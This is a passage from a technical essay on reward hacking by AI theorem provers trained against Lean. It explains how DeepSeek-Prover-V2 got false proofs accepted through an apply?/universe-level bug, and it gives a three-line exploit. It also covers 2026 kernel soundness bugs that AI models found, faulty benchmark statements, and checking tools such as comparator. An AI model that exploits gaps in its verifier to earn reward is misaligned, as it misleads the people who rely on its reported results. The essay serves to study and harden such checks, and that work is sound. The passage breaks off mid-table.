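A scheme that added 0.1 for each tactic before the first error would be much worse. The attempt with a gap would earn 0.5 and the one with an honest mistake 0.3. In a group of one attempt with a gap and three with honest mistakes, standard GRPO would give the attempt with the gap an advantage of +1.73, the same as it gives a real proof among three failures. The prover would learn to leave gaps even though the final check had caught every one.

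If the harness misses the gap and the other three attempts fail, the final reward alone gives the false proof +1.73, which is most of the reinforcement it receives. Kim and Yun's scores would increase the reinforcement of each tactic's first token, including `sorry`, by about 43%, as they would for a real proof.

Other published schemes have similar weaknesses. Ji and colleagues reward correct formatting and successful compilation, so this type of reward is only as reliable as the harness's separate search for placeholders. *Reward-Oracle MCTS* uses its score to guide a search rather than to train a model. It scores each subgoal by adding a critic's rating, from 0 to 1, to the share of proof attempts that compile and pass a scan for `sorry`. The scan missed some proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. With two attempts per subgoal, one such proof would add 0.5 to the subgoal's score and steer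 the search towards that subgoal.

One of DeepSeek's false proofs shows how much an incomplete proof can look like progress. The problem was to show that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The prover stated the right lemma, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but put `apply?` in place of part of the lemma's proof. GasStationManager described the result as a failed attempt to prove a true statement. A reward for stating useful lemmas would have given this attempt credit. DeepSeek used a similar incentive, a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas, though nobody knows whether it had anything to do with the exploit.

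Outside theorem proving, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured what happens when a reward fails to detect a particular fault. Their model had to name the features of a request that explained why a security policy allowed or blocked it. One reward checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Its training reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A model trained on the true score improved to 0.87. Rewards that were inaccurate but still ranked good explanations above bad ones did no harm, which suggests that a small error in tactic scores matters only if gaps score as high as honest steps or higher. The flawed score was the whole reward in these runs, so they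 don't show how it would behave alongside a final check.

### Whether honest proofs crowd out false ones

The best reply to this argument is that good auxiliary rewards also produce more real proofs, and a prover that can find real proofs gains less from exploiting a flaw in the check. GRPO's arithmetic supports this. If the check accepts 30 of 32 attempts, a false proof among them gets an advantage of +0.26, compared with +5.6 if it is the only one accepted.

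Wu and Tang's experiments do too. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, one of their two models kept solving problems honestly instead of going back to rewriting the tests. The other model, which solved fewer problems, still went back to it. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training step, trying caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models went back to cheating.

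This reply works only if the auxiliary reward makes honest proofs much more common. Kim and Yun's tactic scores improved results by about one percentage point, which would crowd out very few proofs that exploit a flaw in the check. On theorems the prover still can't prove, there are no honest proofs to crowd out the exploits, and those theorems are the main reason for adding auxiliary rewards.

### What the view predicts

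Published provers can't settle the question, because the worst cases would be missing from them. Rute points out that developers wouldn't release a prover whose training had collapsed onto an exploit.

A controlled test would use two otherwise identical provers, only one of which gets the auxiliary reward, and a check with a known flaw, such as a harness that ignores the warning for `sorry`. If auxiliary rewards magnify flaws, the prover that gets them should need fewer attempts before the check accepts an invalid proof, and the share of its accepted proofs that exploit the flaw should then rise faster. Counting accepted invalid proofs alone would be misleading, because a prover that finds more proofs of every kind will also find more invalid ones.

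If auxiliary rewards do magnify flaws in the check, further comparisons could show why. If more varied attempts cause the effect, sampling more varied attempts without any auxiliary reward should have a similar effect. If partial credit preserves near misses, gaps that the check catches should become more common before it first accepts an invalid proof, whereas under the final reward alone they should become rarer. If the bonus rewards gaps, the effect should disappear once developers score gaps as errors and change nothing else.

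If honest proofs crowd out hacks, the hacked share should instead fall as the prover gets better at honest proofs. It should not fall on statements that have no honest proof, such as false theorems planted in the training set as canaries.

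## The case that the check need only be strong and quickly repaired

A third position is that every check has flaws, but what matters is how hard they are to reach and how long they last. On this view, a checker is safe enough to train against, with or without auxiliary rewards, if it is small, many people have inspected it, independent programs repeat its work, and its developers fix bugs within hours.

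In 2025, Rute asked Lean's developers for an official standard along these lines. Training would use a fast check, and a slow, complete one would run every night or week and on all final results. If the official tool accepted a wrong proof, the developers would treat that as seriously as a kernel bug, wherever the fault lay. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argued in March 2026 for checking proofs with several independent kernels. Lean's developers have since built much of this.

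### Four levels of checking

In their manual, Lean's developers describe four checks, from the most convenient to the strictest.

The first is a pair of blue ticks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it. The ticks rule out a gap in that proof itself, but not a gap elsewhere, such as in a lemma it uses. Suppose a prover moved the q ∧ p part of p ∧ q ∧ p into a lemma and used `sorry` in place of the lemma's proof. The lemma would carry a warning, but the main theorem would still get its ticks.

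Listing the axioms closes this gap, because `sorryAx` would appear in the list. The list also exposes proofs that rely on Lean's compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits got blue ticks for an absurd proof by exploiting a mismatch between a function's definition and its compiled code. The axiom list revealed that the proof relied on the compiler.

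The third check, lean4checker, reads the files that Lean stores when it builds a project and runs their contents through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a metaprogram (code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file) has added without a kernel check. But lean4checker has no record of the intended theorem, so it can't check whether the file proves it. Rute gives the example of a file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The file passes all three checks, and Lean still displays the statement as "1 + 0 = 0".

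The strictest check, comparator, starts from a separate copy of the statement, so it would notice that + no longer means addition.

Auxiliary rewards mostly rely on something weaker than any of these. Kim and Yun's tactic scores, for example, depend on error messages from Lean's front end, the software that runs tactics and reports problems. Rute considers the front end the buggiest part of the system. Developers can use comparator for the final reward, but not for scores on unfinished proofs, because it only checks finished ones.

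### How comparator works

Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file. For the small theorem it would be:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

A configuration file names the theorem and the axioms that a proof may use. The prover then supplies a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. As *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes it, the program goes through five steps:

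1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can change on the computer. Processing a Lean file can run arbitrary code, and without a sandbox the solution could replace the challenge with an easier theorem.
2. It exports the results to a simpler format, again in a sandbox. Lean loads its own compiled files into memory without validating them, so a corrupted file could take over the program that opened it.
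3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use.
4. It looks for axioms that the configuration doesn't permit.
5. It replays the proof through the kernel.

Henrik Böving, who developed comparator, put its core logic at 176 lines of code, not counting the safeguards around it, in a Lean forum discussion titled *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). An outsider could read that much code in an afternoon.

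Lean's developers warned in an earlier edition of their manual that comparator used only the official kernel. The tool can now run several kernels, and the developers recommend this for any proof that might be malicious. Lean comes with four besides the official one: con-leche and con-ron, which are formally verified; lean4lean, which is partly verified; and nanoda, an independent program written in Rust. A false proof must get past every kernel the user has switched on.

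Even then, users have to trust the soundness of Lean's logic, comparator's own code and the sandbox. The documentation includes a workaround for a known hole in the sandbox. Users also have to assume that no bug affects all the kernels and that the challenge file states the right theorem.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need another judge. If the challenge were to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, Comparator would accept a solution that gave "the Riemann hypothesis" as its answer and trivially proved that this answer is equivalent to the hypothesis.

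### The kernel bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for ways to prove False. It found seven in Rocq (another major proof assistant), two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

The official kernel's good record ended in July, when Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator withstood it because it replays the exported proof separately from the code that produced it.

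Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you can reach 1 from any positive whole number by repeatedly halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted the disproof.

The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part, but the older version missed a particular error, and Kumar's proof put an expression with that error there. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Comparator did not protect against this either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

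More bugs followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Comparator's design was enough to stop three of them. The other two could get through it unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Later in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further routes to a proof of False, which the company's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes how other kernels fared against these:

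| Fix released | Fault in the official kernel | Stopped by | Not stopped by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Open to code running in its own process (Hulin) | comparator | |
| 28 July | Missing check in a kind of definition (Kumar) | up-to-date nanoda | lean4lean, week-old nanoda |
| 21 August | Answers that depended on earlier queries | nanoda | |
| 21 August | Faulty test for what counts as a proposition | probably lean4lean | nanoda |
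| 21 August | Memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda | |

At least one of the August bugs was already in Lean when Stérin's search found nothing. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a regression test for the fault involving earlier queries, shows that Lean 4.28.0 had it, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) dates that release to 17 February. A clean result from one model is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger model would find a few months later. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

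### When a second kernel helps

The usual argument for a second kernel relies on multiplying error rates. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is a false proof that fools the official kernel, and one in 10,000 is a false proof that fools nanoda. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 100 million fools both. The chance of even one such proof is then under 1% in 819,200 attempts, the equivalent of 100 training rounds of the size used for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

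For false proofs in general,

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first does)

The last factor is one in 10,000 only if proofs that fool the first kernel are no more likely than others to fool the second. If a tenth of them also fool the second, the expected number of false accepts in those 100 rounds rises from 0.008 to about 8.

A tenth may be too low, since nanoda shared one of the three bugs that OpenAI's models found. Three bugs are far too few for a reliable rate, and the share of bugs isn't the same as the share of proofs, but a third is far higher than one in 10,000.

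Kernels may well fail together, because they all implement the same difficult rules and their developers borrow code, as with lean4lean. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for checkers, had 36 entries, but several were variants of one another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another checker that began as a copy of nanoda. Kernels can also depend on the same software. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, have bugs that can make Lean accept false results, and only a kernel that doesn't use GMP is sure to catch these. Lean4lean and con-leche are themselves Lean programs, so a fault in Lean's runtime, like the memory corruption in the table, could affect them too.

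Still, using several different kernels helps. Probably none of the five bugs in the table would have got a false proof past up-to-date versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean run together, with comparator handling the export. This is the best evidence for the middle view.

But even kernels with unrelated bugs can fail together if something selects for proofs that exploit both. A random exploit of the official kernel would almost never have triggered nanoda's separate bug, but Kumar's proof did because its construction fitted both bugs.

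Training with only a final reward selects less efficiently for proofs that fool the check. If a proof must pass both kernels, fooling one earns no reward, so the prover has to exploit a flaw in each kernel in the same attempt before training can reinforce either exploit. Auxiliary rewards can remove this protection. Suppose the developers also reward successful compilation, as Ji and colleagues did. Compiling a Lean file normally runs the official kernel, so a proof that fools only that kernel now earns some reward. If the prover learns to write such proofs in a tenth of its attempts, one attempt in 100,000 fools both kernels, even if the kernels fail independently. That is a thousandfold increase without any change to the final check.

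### Bug hunts and training runs

People found all the kernel bugs in the table using general-purpose models, mostly while looking for bugs. None was found during a prover's training run. Kumar's case is the closest to a prover's work, since it ended in a purported proof about a famous problem, but it too involved a person working with a model.

These exploits are hard to write by accident. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three August bugs needed deliberately constructed input, not ordinary source code. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because the front end would have caught the error. A prover that writes only tactics is unlikely to stumble on this, and a harness can forbid metaprogramming. DeepSeek's prover, by contrast, got invalid proofs accepted with an ordinary tactic and no kernel bug.

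Relying on this difference for long would be risky, though, because provers start from language models, and the better ones can write metaprograms and may have read about the bugs. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that nanoda's developer had fixed the second bug only a week earlier, but he can't rule out that his model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested another explanation for the timing, that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura commented, as quoted in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026).

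Deliberately hunting for exploits strengthens the check, because the hunters report what they find and each exploit can become a test for every other kernel. Lean Kernel Arena tested sonanoda on 49 invalid proofs, and by late November the Arena's collection had grown to 97.

### How long a bug stays open

Kiran Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and published a new release the same day. That repair was very fast, but the hour covers only the time from report to fix.

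By then Kumar's repository had been public for three days. The bug was far older, since Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. The fault involving earlier queries was in Lean's releases for at least six months. If a training round took ten minutes, an hour would cover six rounds, and three days would cover 432 rounds and about 3.5 million attempts. Gopinathan filed a report, but a prover that had found the exploit by itself would not have, and it could have been earning rewards for the exploit all that time.

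A fix also has to reach the people who train provers, and they often stay on old versions so that their libraries and benchmarks keep working. Kim and Yun, for example, used a version that predates the fix for the gap DeepSeek's prover exploited, although newer versions were available. *comparator*, Axiom Math's documentation for its online checking service, lists Lean 4.21.0 as the only version its comparator supports, and that version is older than every fix in the table. Publishing a bug makes these old versions less secure, since the next generation of models may learn the exploit from the report.

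Installing the fix does not undo what the prover has learned. The exploit earns 0 under the repaired check, but GRPO discourages it only if other attempts at the same theorem succeed. The exploit would therefore last longest on the hardest theorems. An auxiliary reward could keep strengthening it if it scored attempts that use the exploit above other failed attempts. It is safer to recheck the stored proofs with the new kernel, find the first one that was wrongly accepted, and restart training from a copy of the model saved before then.

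### What a strict check costs

Developers rarely use the strictest check during training because it is slow. Böving found that comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a solution to an Erdős problem, and guessed that training would need something closer to one second. Jannis Limperg, another participant in the discussion, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a batch of proofs is checked.

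Faster kernels would speed up comparator only to a limited extent. The fastest entry in Lean Kernel Arena checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 63 seconds of processor time, compared with 16 minutes for nanoda and almost 34 for the official kernel. But Böving said that comparator spends most of its time building and exporting the files, which are the steps that protect against malicious code.

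One shortcut is to treat theorems from a trusted library as axioms, so that the kernel doesn't have to check their proofs again. Rute expected people to do this anyway and thought the risk small. Böving was reluctant to offer a fast mode in the official tool, because a pass would then no longer have one clear meaning. Rute agreed that the official tool's result should be final, but warned that without a fast and reasonably trustworthy alternative, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit Lean's front end.

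Developers have mostly chosen faster checks. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu described the "crude check" behind the benchmark results of Seed-Prover, a prover from ByteDance. It accepted proofs that produced no errors or `sorry` warnings and used only the three standard axioms. For final results, his team also compared the proved statement with the original. Axiom Math likewise presents comparator as a slower, more thorough alternative to its normal proof check. The Lean developers' benchmark, *lean eval*, applies both comparator and nanoda to submissions, but a benchmark has far fewer proofs to check than a training run.

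Strict checking may require less computation than these choices suggest. Running comparator on all 8,192 attempts in one of DeepSeek's rounds would take about 45 hours of processor time. But as Rute noted, a proof that doesn't build needs no further checking. If 1% of attempts pass the fast check, comparator has to check only 82 proofs, which takes 27 minutes on one core or about 20 seconds on 82 cores. Fewer proofs reach comparator when the theorems are harder, so the strict check uses the least processor time where a single false accept would get the most reinforcement.

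## Whether the kernel is the part that fails

The defence of auxiliary rewards assumes that the kernel check decides whether a proof is accepted, so it matters whether proofs can bypass that check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false proofs of 2025 never reached the kernel, so they needed no kernel bug.

### A skill that turned out to be a bug

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that their large model, with 671 billion parameters, had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. Under the heading "skill discovery", they also reported that their small model, with 7 billion parameters, had solved 13 problems that the large one missed. The small model often used lemmas about cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and these lemmas were absent from the large model's proofs.

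The small model's scores on PutnamBench looked odd. Both models could either reason in ordinary language before writing a proof or write the proof straight away, and reasoning usually helped. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it raised the small model's score on MiniF2F from 73.2% to 79.9%. On PutnamBench, however, the small model solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without, which was more than the 16 the large model solved without reasoning.

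A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out on the Lean forum that both cardinal proofs printed in the paper used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Pietro Monticone then found a third such proof, the one about non-negative numbers whose product is 1, among the 439 MiniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published.

### How the theorem disappeared

When `apply?` finds no lemma that settles the goal, it closes the goal with `sorryAx` so that the user can carry on, and Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, gave this warning when Monticone tried `apply?` on a bare claim of False, so the tactic alone was not enough to fool the harness.

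The exploit also needed an error about universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types to keep out paradoxes. A proof may not introduce a universe level that its theorem leaves out. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, reduced the exploit to three lines:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _   -- brings in a level that the theorem doesn't mention
  apply?           -- settles nothing and leaves a hidden sorry
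```

Lean 4.9.0 processed this without an error or a warning. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why:

1. `apply?` fills the goal with a "synthetic" sorry, a kind that Lean uses to keep going after an error. Any code that inserts one should report an error first, but `apply?` didn't.
2. Lean then finds the stray universe level and prepares an error message, which includes part of the proof.
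3. Because that part contains a synthetic sorry, Lean treats the message as a consequence of an error it has already reported, and drops it.
4. The error still stops elaboration. Lean never reaches the step that would add the theorem, send it to the kernel and print the warning about `sorry`.

The result is a file with no errors, no warnings and no theorem `f`. Any later proof that tried to use `f` would fail.

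In the printed PutnamBench proofs, the stray level came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns a cardinal into an ordinary whole number. So at least part of the small model's new skill was triggering the bug. The trick would have worked on any theorem, true or false, as long as the proof contained a stray level. Otherwise Lean gave its warning and the attempt received no reward, which may be why the exploit didn't spread to every proof.

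### What the checks would have shown

Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover and on early preparations for this one, said that the earlier harness relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. Such a harness treats the absence of a warning as a successful check.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through other checks that DeepSeek could have used. Several of them would have missed the false proofs too:

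| Check | Result in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| Searching the proof for the word `sorry` | passes, because the word isn't there |
| Building the file and reading the messages | passes, because Lean reports no error and no `sorry` |
| lean4checker | passes, because there is no theorem to check |
| `#print axioms` | reports that the theorem doesn't exist |
| Comparison with the given theorem | reports that the theorem is missing |

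The axiom listing would have exposed the proofs, though not in the intended way. It would not have shown `sorryAx`, because there was no theorem whose axioms it could list. A harness that rejected a proof only on finding `sorryAx` in the output would therefore have accepted these. A harness that required a list containing nothing but the three standard axioms would have rejected them. (In a later proof by the small model, described in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, the list did show `sorryAx`.)

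The axiom listing was not fully reliable either. In Lean 4.19.0, then the current version, forum members found that a theorem with a plain `sorry` and a stray universe level produced an error message, but `#print axioms` reported that it depended on no axioms. A harness that checked both the error messages and the axiom listing would have caught this fault as well as the one in the old version, where the messages were misleading but the listing helped.

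Comparing proofs with the given theorem worked best. Rob Lewis adapted his autograder for students' homework to the old version of Lean, and it flagged the missing theorem. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify overnight on DeepSeek's published MiniF2F solutions. The known false proof failed, as did one other proof, which passed later with more memory.

A newer version of Lean would also have stopped this exploit, because a change in 4.13.0 had blocked the method that DeepSeek's models used, apparently before anyone had noticed the problem. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the version current at the time, and Lean's developers fixed that in 4.20.0.

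*LeanTree* (2025) describes a proof search tool that takes the simpler precaution of disabling `apply?` by default. This loses a few valid proofs, since the tactic sometimes finds a lemma that settles the goal. It also protects against only one tactic, whereas requiring the theorem to exist protects against any exploit that makes it disappear, including those nobody has found yet.

### The corrected scores

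The large model's PutnamBench score changed little under review. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, checked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify, and every one passed, so the `apply?` exploit had not inflated the score. But when he compared the proofs with the original problems, he found that two of the Lean statements had mistakes that made the problems much easier. Correcting those statements lowered the score to 47 of 657.

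In a mid-2025 revision of their paper, Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and wrote that the behaviour was absent from the large model's output. GasStationManager noticed that the false proof was also gone from the published MiniF2F solutions and that the large model's score in one category had fallen from 18 out of 18 to 17. These changes suggest that the large model had used the exploit at least once.

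That problem came from the validation half of MiniF2F, which DeepSeek also used in training. The false proof therefore probably counted as a success during training as well as in the published results.

The same gap produced very different shares of false accepts on the two benchmarks. Of the 439 published MiniF2F solutions, one (0.2%) was a false accept. Of the 23 PutnamBench solutions the small model found without reasoning, at least two (9%) were false, and the share would be 57% if all 13 of the surprising ones were. PutnamBench is much harder, so fewer of the accepted solutions were real proofs.

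### Whether the consistency reward played a part

Early in training, Ren and colleagues used a consistency reward that penalized proofs for leaving out planned lemmas, because the model's proofs often departed from its plans.

The reward could have encouraged the use of `apply?`, since the false proof about numbers whose product is 1 stated its main lemma without proving it. On the forum, Auguste Poiroux came closest to suggesting a link, though his point was about subgoals rather than the reward. He guessed that, because DeepSeek split theorems into subgoals, `apply?` might have been the model's only way past a subgoal it couldn't prove.

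Xin also said that he had seen no `apply?` in the proofs of the previous version, although its harness worked the same way. This fits the idea that something new in the second version was responsible. The consistency reward was new, but so were the much larger model, the longer proofs and most of the training method.

Some evidence also counts against a link. The small model's surprising results came when it wrote proofs without reasoning first, so it had no written plan to follow. It had learned to work this way partly through expert iteration, in which developers train the model on its own proofs that the harness accepts. This training would reinforce an accepted `apply?` proof without any auxiliary reward. But the small model also went through reinforcement learning, and what it learned there could have carried over.

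The final reward and the gap in the harness are enough to explain what happened. The case is good evidence that provers find such gaps, but not that auxiliary rewards help them do so.

### Trusting the compiler

A proof can also pass a correctly working kernel while depending on something the kernel hasn't checked. Some theorems can be proved by a long calculation. The tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation itself, which can be slow. `native_decide` compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. The kernel then checks only that the theorem follows from that axiom.

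*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that this requires trusting the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. Bugs in compiled code, and functions for which programmers have supplied a separate fast version, have already led to proofs of False.

A small bug can be enough to get a false proof accepted, as Trail of Bits showed in September 2026 with a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relied on a function that extracts part of a string. If the requested part is a single byte at a position far beyond the end of the string, the function should return an empty string. Its logical definition does, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it was "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

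The kernel worked correctly here. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. The developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, but the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code remained for five days. A prover in training could have exploited it for reward throughout that time if its harness allowed `native_decide`.

Allowing only the three standard axioms also closes this gap, but it rejects some legitimate proofs. Oleg Murk found that SafeVerify rejected a proof by `native_decide` that 2 + 2 = 4. Losing that proof matters little, but the same rule excludes legitimate proofs that depend on calculations too long for the kernel.

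### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Faulty statements are harder to deal with. One MiniF2F problem gives the equation

(⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5

and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2), which is 121/25. Its Lean version wrote the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean took 1 and 4 as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the power was 0. The root became 1, and the given equation became 1 = 1/5. A false assumption implies everything, so the theorem was true whatever the answer.

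DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the statement by deriving a contradiction from the assumption. Kimina-Prover, another prover trained by reinforcement learning, had not found this shortcut. Even if every part of the harness worked perfectly, any number of independent kernels would accept the proof, because it correctly proves the statement in the file. This is still a false accept, since the proof doesn't solve the intended problem.

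Such mistakes are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that automated checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks found 398 machine-certified faults in about 10,000 statements, counting copies separately. Of these faults, 208 were in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover, and 199 of the 208 involved axioms.

One of the ProverBench problems concerns an additive function T from pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The Lean version stated the two values as axioms:

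```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5
```

These axioms apply to every additive function of this kind, including the one that is always 0, so the first axiom implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from it in one line. A harness that accepts the problem's axioms makes the theorem trivial to prove, while one that allows only the three standard axioms rejects even a proof that uses the problem's axioms as intended. The problem needs to be restated with the two values as assumptions about T.

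Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, pointed out that contradictory axioms might have inflated DeepSeek's score on its own benchmark. Not all of the 199 axioms are contradictory, since some only carry the result of part (a) of a problem over to part (b). But Niels Voss found errors in the first three problems he looked at. One contained an undefined variable, which Lean silently treated as an arbitrary number, making the theorem false.

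The revised DeepSeek paper describes a case in which the prover exploited contradictory assumptions in a problem from CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes what seems to be the same problem, which is about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period and no word could meet the requirement.

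Research problems have the same weakness. In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the list of Paul Erdős's open problems, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found an easy proof. A surprisingly short proof is a good sign that a statement should be checked again.

### How much harm a faulty statement does

A faulty statement does less damage than a gap in the harness in at least one respect. Using `apply?` with a stray universe level worked on any theorem, but a contradiction in the assumptions helps only with the theorem that contains it, so a prover can get credit for only as many theorems this way as there are broken statements.

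False accepts can still make up a large share of solved theorems if the prover solves few of the sound ones. Suppose 1% of the theorems in a training set have contradictory assumptions, and the prover solves all of these. If it also solves 80% of the sound theorems, about one solved theorem in 80 is a false accept. If it solves only 7% of them, roughly DeepSeek's rate on PutnamBench, about one in eight is. Training also rewards looking for contradictions. Forum members suspected that DeepSeek's prover had learned to recognise faulty statements during training, although one proof is weak evidence.

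Other mistakes make a statement impossible to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested two provers on 20 such statements, and neither solved any. After corrections, DeepSeek's small model solved three and an 8-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover solved two. These mistakes lower benchmark scores. If an attempt at such a theorem earns the final reward during training, it must have relied on a flaw somewhere other than the statement.

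Automated tools find only some of the mistakes. In the same audit, language models compared 92 Lean statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but someone still has to decide what the original problem meant.

Auxiliary rewards create a further difficulty when the prover writes its own lemmas, because there is no intended version to compare them with. Floris van Doorn posted part of a DeepSeek proof in which the model proved p = 2 three times within ten steps, with a separate one-line proof each time. Such repetition is harmless under the final reward. If every proved subgoal earned a bonus, however, the model would be rewarded for all three, and the kernel would accept them because each proof is valid.

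### What a perfect kernel would have changed

If DeepSeek had trained its provers against a kernel with no bugs, the `apply?` proofs would still have earned the final reward, because the harness relied on Lean's messages. The proofs from contradictory assumptions would also have passed, because they are valid.

Lean users disagreed about what to call the `apply?` flaw. Patrick Massot objected to any suggestion that it was a soundness bug, a term that covers only faults in the kernel. He thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which didn't check that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute dropped the term but maintained that AI researchers couldn't rely on Lean's command line and axiom listing alone.

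Massot's diagnosis suggests a better condition than a kernel that cannot be fooled. DeepSeek's harness required only that no errors be reported. A harness should instead give the final reward only when it has positive evidence that the kernel accepted the given theorem, using only permitted axioms.

Defenders of auxiliary rewards can reply that this is ordinary engineering, and that tools such as comparator now do most of it. That reply is convincing for the harness and the axioms. Once those parts work, the kernel decides which proofs pass, so its bugs become the next concern.

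Even a perfect kernel can't detect a formal statement that expresses the wrong theorem. Tsoukalas compared 49 proofs with the original problems after a strict checker had passed them all, and found two faulty statements. The same problem can arise in a training set, which may contain 10,000 statements, many of them translated by a language model.

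## Whether broader search finds more false proofs

DeepSeek's small prover had learned to get `apply?` proofs accepted, so it is a good subject for testing whether a wider search produces more false accepts. A search could discover an exploit that the prover would otherwise almost never write, or increase the use of one that the prover already writes occasionally. Developers can look for an existing exploit before training by sampling proofs and auditing the accepted ones, but a clean audit is much less reassuring if search discovers new exploits.

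### Guided search with a frozen prover

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang compared two ways of getting proofs from the same frozen model, meaning one that is no longer being trained. In plain sampling, the model makes 32 or 128 separate attempts to prove each theorem. Guided search spreads the same number of attempts over four rounds. In each round, the model proposes four possible next steps in ordinary English, then writes complete Lean proofs that follow each step, two per step with a budget of 32 and eight with a budget of 128.

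A step's score, as mentioned earlier, is a critic's rating plus the share of its proofs that compile and pass a scan for `sorry`, so a false proof can draw more attempts to that step. The model acts as its own critic here. To decide where to look next, the search works down from the theorem and at each level picks the step with the highest value of

Q + √2 · √(ln M / N)

Q is the step's average score, including the scores of later steps that build on it. N is the number of times the search has visited the step, and M is the number of times it has visited the step before. The first term is higher for steps that have scored well, and the second is higher for steps that the search has rarely visited.

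Afterwards, Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`. If a discarded proof contained `apply?` or another known warning sign, they also deleted that part and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled. They used Lean 4.15.0, in which proofs of this kind could still get past the scan.

One discarded proof tried to show that a power tower of n twos and a power tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. The prover set up an induction on n. In the difficult step it tried `omega`, then a case split, then a simplifier, and finally `apply?`. It wrapped each in `try` so that a failure wouldn't stop the proof. The remaining lines mostly passed the supposed result along. In this proof, at least, the prover turned to the exploit only after legitimate tactics had failed.

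### More proofs of both kinds

On the 659 problems of PutnamBench, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B produced these results:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | False accepts | Real proofs | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
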